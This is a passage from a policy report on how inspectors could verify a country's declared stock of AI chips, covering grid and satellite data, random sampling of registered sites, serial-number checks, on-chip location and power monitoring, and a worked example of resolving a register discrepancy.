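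But a steady load does not identify AI work. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run day and night, as do data centres that do no AI work. Cryptocurrency mines are especially similar to AI data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the US Energy Information Administration of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW per site. The largest reach 500 MW. At 1 MW, similar customers also include large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of similar customers.

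Analysts also have to distinguish capacity from consumption. Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 MW of capacity that averages 70 MW uses about 613 gigawatt-hours a year. An analyst who divided that figure by the hours in a year and applied the conversion formula would miss 30% of the chips.

Grid records can be incomplete even for known sites, since some generate their own power. In Southaven, Mississippi, xAI installed gas turbines for its data centres. Groups that sued the company in April 2026 believed there were 33, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the difference may reflect new deliveries, but relying on any one of these counts would be risky.

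Access to electricity records is a bigger obstacle. Inspectors can get satellite images without the declaring state's permission, but grid records usually come from a utility that the state regulates or owns. An agreement could require states to report the annual electricity use of each declared site, which would help inspectors check the register. To find undeclared sites, inspectors would also need records for other large electricity customers, and governments would probably resist handing over records that included weapons factories.

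### A floor under the national total

When outsiders add up the sites they have identified, the result is a minimum for the country, because there may be others they haven't found. The United States offers a real example. The five largest sites by computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue are all American:

| Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 |
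| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 |
| Google Pryor (North) | 637,000 |
| Total | 4,355,000 |

Even if every estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, these five sites would hold 3.1 million H100-equivalents. An American declaration of 2 million for late 2026 would therefore be false, and anyone could show this using public data on the five sites.

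Confirming an American figure would be much harder. Applying the American share of 72% to the earlier world estimate of 33 million gives about 24 million for mid-2026. A declaration of 15 million would omit more than a third of that and still be well above the minimum set by the five sites. Adding the rest of the catalogue would raise that minimum considerably, but not to 24 million.

For China, the minimum total that public data supports is too low to be of much use. Horinger's 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 were under 2% of the total that the ministry published for the end of June. Outsiders would need reliable estimates for dozens more Chinese sites before they could check whether the published total is too low.

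How well outsiders can detect hidden computing power in the invented country depends on the kind of declaration. Suppose they find its four sites of 200,000 H100-equivalents and 20 of its 30 sites of 20,000, for a total of 1.2 million. Allowing for an overall error of a factor of 1.4, they can be fairly confident that the country has at least 860,000. If the government declares only a national total of 1.2 million, it has hidden 800,000, and nothing in the images contradicts the declaration. If it files an itemised register and leaves out one of the four largest sites, outsiders can point to the missing entry without knowing the national total.

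Images and the chip balance can also make up for each other's weaknesses. With good records, the balance for this country would detect 200,000 missing H100-equivalents only about 70% of the time. If the missing chips were all at one site, they would need 170 to 250 MW of IT power, far above the minimum that Clymer's program could detect. The balance doesn't depend on how large each site is, so it is the better check on the 600,000 H100-equivalents that the country has at sites of 3,000 or fewer, though it can't show which site's figure is wrong.

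These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. They think outsiders could not completely rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Chips with no traced owner could be in such sites. There is little evidence on concealment, and they call the uncertainty large.

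How much of that uncertainty is tolerable depends on the agreement. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 0.5% of the invented country's total and would hardly matter for a comparison of national strength, but in little more than a day it could complete a training run that Scher and colleagues would ban. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, when they discussed a ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the two governments disagreed about how many inspections would make up for this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, not a scientific result. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

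## Counting chips on site and settling discrepancies

Trade records, satellite images and electricity data can show that a declared figure is implausible, but only inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips. They will rarely have the time or permission to visit every site, so they have to inspect a sample of them.

### Drawing the sites

Suppose a share f of the sites in a register have false entries. If inspectors visit n sites at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is about:

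probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the entries is false, a visit to check one entry at random has a 1 − f chance of checking a correct one. The chance that n such visits all check correct entries is (1 − f)^n. If 5% of the entries are false, 59 visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

| Share of sites misdeclared | Visits for a 90% chance | Visits for a 95% chance | Chance with 18 visits |
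|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 98% |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 17% |

The last column uses the number of inspections New START allowed each side per year, as given in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024).

The number of visits needed hardly depends on the size of the country. If 5% of the entries in a register are false, inspectors need about 59 visits for a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, whether the register lists 3,000 sites or 30,000. Small registers need slightly fewer visits because inspectors don't visit the same site twice. If seven of the invented country's 134 large sites had false entries, 46 visits would give the same chance.

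Giving every site the same chance of being visited is a poor use of visits, because most sites are small. The next table compares two ways to allocate 18 visits among those 134 sites.

| Size of each site (H100-equivalents) | Number of sites | Visits if all sites have an equal chance | Visits if large sites come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 20,000 | 30 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 13.4 | 5 |
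| Capacity inspected | | 228,000 (13%) | 995,000 (59%) |

If the country leaves 100,000 chips off the entry for one of its four largest sites, a random draw that gives every site the same chance will include that site only 13% of the time. Inspectors who visit all four every year will always include it. The country could instead spread the 100,000 chips across its 100 small sites. If each could take at most 3,000 more, the country would have to falsify 34 entries, and five random visits to small sites would hit at least one of those 88% of the time. Inspectors still need to visit some small sites, because otherwise the country would know it could hide chips there without being caught.

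### Counting at a site

At the port campus in the first register, which declares 70,000 H100s, inspectors would start by counting the racks. There should be about 2,190 if each rack holds four servers and each server holds eight chips. The inspectors would then open a random sample to check that each rack contains 32 chips of the declared model. By the same formula, if 5% of the racks are empty or hold something else, opening 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

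Inspectors then match serial numbers in both directions. They pick numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, which exposes entries for chips that don't exist. They also pick chips in the hall and look them up in the register, which exposes chips that the state left out. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), chips often carry a serial number that inspectors can read both digitally and on the chip itself, and a match shows that the owner hasn't secretly resold the chip. Serial numbers also make it hard to show inspectors the same chips at two sites in one week. An operator who doesn't want foreigners in the building could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

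Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that inspectors match chip identifiers to declared inventories. They warned that an operator could hide hardware or falsify the logs of what the chips had done, though falsified logs matter little if inspectors only want to count chips.

Counting also takes little labor. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, including reading their logs and looking for signs of tampering. Eighteen visits that check 59 chips each would cover 1,062 chips, about a year's work for one inspector.

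Policing a limit on training runs takes far more inspectors. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. That would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The calculation assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That equals 30 million H100s, close to the estimate of the world's stock for mid-2026. The calculation also assumes that chips regularly log traces of the model they are training, which would require secure firmware from chipmakers. Enforcing the limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would take about 2,300 inspectors by the same method.

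Baker reached a similar range in 2023 with a simpler method. If a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear material, so the lower half of that range looks manageable for an agency of its size.

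### Chips and sites missing from the register

Random visits can't reveal undeclared sites, such as the unlisted warehouse in the first example, because inspectors choose sites only from the register. To find undeclared sites, they need a list that the state did not write, such as chipmakers' sales records. A computer could compare the serial number of every chip sold to the country with those in the register. A state that wants to hide a chip must then either leave its number out, which the comparison would reveal, or list the chip at a false location. Suppose the country lists 2 million chips but keeps 50,000 of them (2.5%) in an unlisted warehouse. If inspectors draw 119 serial numbers at random from the register and ask to see those chips before the state has time to move any, they have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that is not where it should be.

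Baker and colleagues propose a version of this in which inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips but would be less reliable. Tracking suits new chips best, because nobody has kept central records of the millions already in use. Like the chip balance, tracking could miss smuggled chips and chips from a domestic factory whose records the state controls.

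When a satellite image, a gap in the chip balance or an informant points to a building, inspectors need the right to go there quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such visits, called challenge inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, according to Wasil and colleagues. A deadline of a day or two would leave a state little time to empty the building before inspectors arrived. Removing 50,000 chips in eight-chip servers would mean moving 6,250 heavy machines, and the power and cooling equipment would stay behind.

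Informants may be the best source on unlisted sites, since workers have to install the racks and connect the power. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information brings in. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, while a warehouse of boxed chips may need only a few dozen trusted staff. Governments can also stop employees from contacting a foreign inspector, so both groups suggest regular in-person interviews.

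### What instruments could add

Inspectors might visit a site for a few days a year. Between visits, several kinds of equipment could show whether the chips stay there and what they are doing.

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Delays can only make the chip seem further away. With several servers, inspectors can confirm roughly which region a chip is in, but not which building.

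*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the software version of this check near-term and cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect the check to take two to four years, mainly because of the secret key. They doubt that today's chips could protect the key from a determined government, and anyone who extracts it can answer from a different machine in the right place. The two estimates are compatible because setting up the servers is easier than protecting the key. The check also works only for chips that are switched on and connected, so inspectors would still need to visit boxed chips.

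Power sensors are used to check whether the chips did more work than the state declared. If an operator reports that a hall stood idle in May but the sensors recorded full load, somebody used it. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting training from power data. Software that also uses network and chip data has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators weren't trying to fool it. According to Baker and colleagues, achieving a small margin of error might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

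To test a declared training run, inspectors could repeat part of it. The developer would give them the code, the data, and saved copies of the model from before and after a randomly chosen stretch, and the inspectors would check whether they get nearly the same result. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a month. Both sides have to trust the computers used. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side provide and secure the chips, while the state being inspected controls what information leaves the building. Even then, a developer might be able to fake records that pass the test, and a successful repeat doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run.

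| Method | What it would add to a declared total | Stated readiness | Cost or main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and serial numbers | Whether listed chips exist | Under a year (Scher and Thiergart) | One inspector per 1,000 chips a year |
| Jointly monitored gates | Whether chips leave between visits | Under two years (Scher and Thiergart) | Permanent foreign access |
| Location checks in software | Whether chips are still in the region | Near-term, or two to four years | Under $1 million for the servers |
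| Location device added to existing chips | The same, with better protection of the key | One to two years, plus a year to produce and fit | Temporary access to every chip |
| Power sensors | Whether use exceeds what was declared | Needs research | Possibly one per chip |
| Network taps, which sample data passing between chips | Whether the chips did the declared job | Needs research | New hardware for the strongest version |
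| Repeating part of a run | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs research | A cluster that both sides trust |
| Operation counters in chips | The total work done | 18 months to four years, plus four to spread | Under 1% of the chip's circuitry in one design |
| Whistleblowers | Leads to undeclared sites | Ready now (Baker and colleagues) | Rewards and protection |

Security features built into chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues describe several that researchers broke on small budgets, and estimate that replacing 4 million insecure H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can find traces of tampering, as they can with the IAEA's seals. That standard seems sufficient for a declaration, because inspectors will be handling a sample of the chips anyway.

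The main studies differ on how much to expect from new technology. Wasil and colleagues treat hardware methods as a long-term goal and sort their ten verification methods by whose consent each requires. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of checks (chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The plan includes running confidential tests in a data centre that both sides have verified. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the most recent of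 the five, finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature.

Most of this pessimism concerns what chips compute, not how many there are. Physical inspection is feasible now, according to Scher and Thiergart and to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and a register needs little more than a database and honest staff. The studies also assume demanding conditions. Harack and colleagues, for example, suppose that developers can train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors must cover small sites too. For a national total, small sites matter only in proportion to the chips they hold. The main obstacle to checking a total is that governments may not let inspectors in.

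### From a mismatch to a finding

Inspectors will find discrepancies even at honest sites, so the agreement has to specify what happens next. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence. These begin with requests for clarification and escalate through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. A declaration system could use a shorter sequence, as in the following invented example.

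On 20 April, inspectors visit Lakeside, one of the invented country's sites with 20,000 H100s. The register gives the site's stock as of 31 March, so the inspectors first adjust for deliveries since then.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Declared for 31 March | 20,000 |
| Delivered from 1 to 20 April | +1,000 |
| Expected on 20 April | 21,000 |
| Counted on 20 April | 23,000 |
| Difference | 2,000 |

**Tolerance band.** The agreement lets a site's chip count differ from its entry by up to 1%, to allow for repairs and late paperwork. For Lakeside that is about 200 chips, and the discrepancy there is larger, so the inspectors have to act. The band can be much narrower than the one for the chip balance because inspectors count the chips instead of estimating them.

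**Request for clarification.** The government has 14 days to reply. It explains that 1,200 of the chips came from another site, Hillside, in early March, and that the operator forgot to update the register. The company bought the other 800 in February and left them off its return.

**Corrected return.** The government now lists the 1,200 chips at Lakeside instead of Hillside, which leaves the national total unchanged. It also adds the 800 chips. It must attach supporting records because inspectors had already pointed out the discrepancy. The invoices show that the 800 chips came from a broker's consignment of 7,000. The serial numbers of the other 6,200 are not in the register.

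**Further visits.** At Hillside, inspectors confirm that the 1,200 chips are gone, so that nobody counts them twice. They also ask to see the broker's warehouse within 48 hours. The government agrees, and the inspectors find 6,200 H100s in boxes.

The warehouse is well above the country's reporting threshold of 1,000, so the state broke its duty to declare it, whether or not officials knew about it. Baker and colleagues suggest that a government that reports a violation itself is less likely to be behind it. This government did not report the warehouse, but it did let the inspectors in. The inspectorate could record a breach without alleging deceit, require all chip brokers to file returns, and schedule extra visits over the next year.

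If the government had refused the warehouse visit, the inspectorate should have treated the refusal itself as a breach, because otherwise any state with something to hide would do best to refuse.

The 7,000 missing chips add 0.35% to the national total of 2 million, and no chip balance would have revealed them. An omission of this size hardly matters if the declaration is meant to reassure rivals, but it would be serious under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

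It also matters who judges whether a discrepancy is a violation. The IAEA reports apparent violations and leaves penalties to governments, mostly through the UN Security Council. A third-party inspectorate for compute could work the same way. Baker and colleagues think states would trust it more readily than a rival's inspectors, though it would take longer to set up and would lack the great powers' intelligence capabilities. If the United States and China inspected each other, each would judge the other's explanations, and the only sanction might be to stop complying as well.

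### What a bare total leaves untested

If the country had declared only its total of 2 million, the inspectors at Lakeside would have counted 23,000 chips with no entry to compare them with. They would have had no serial numbers to look up, and so no reason to ask about the broker.

If a state declares only a national total, inspectors have no list of sites to sample from, so they would have to count nearly every chip in the country to confirm it. National counts by chip model would help slightly, because finding a model that the state hadn't declared would show that the declaration was incomplete.

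A sealed register with one numbered entry per site would let inspectors sample sites without the state publishing its list. Inspectors would draw entry numbers at random, and the state would open only those entries and admit inspectors to those sites. If the state also published the size band of each entry, inspectors could visit the largest sites most often.
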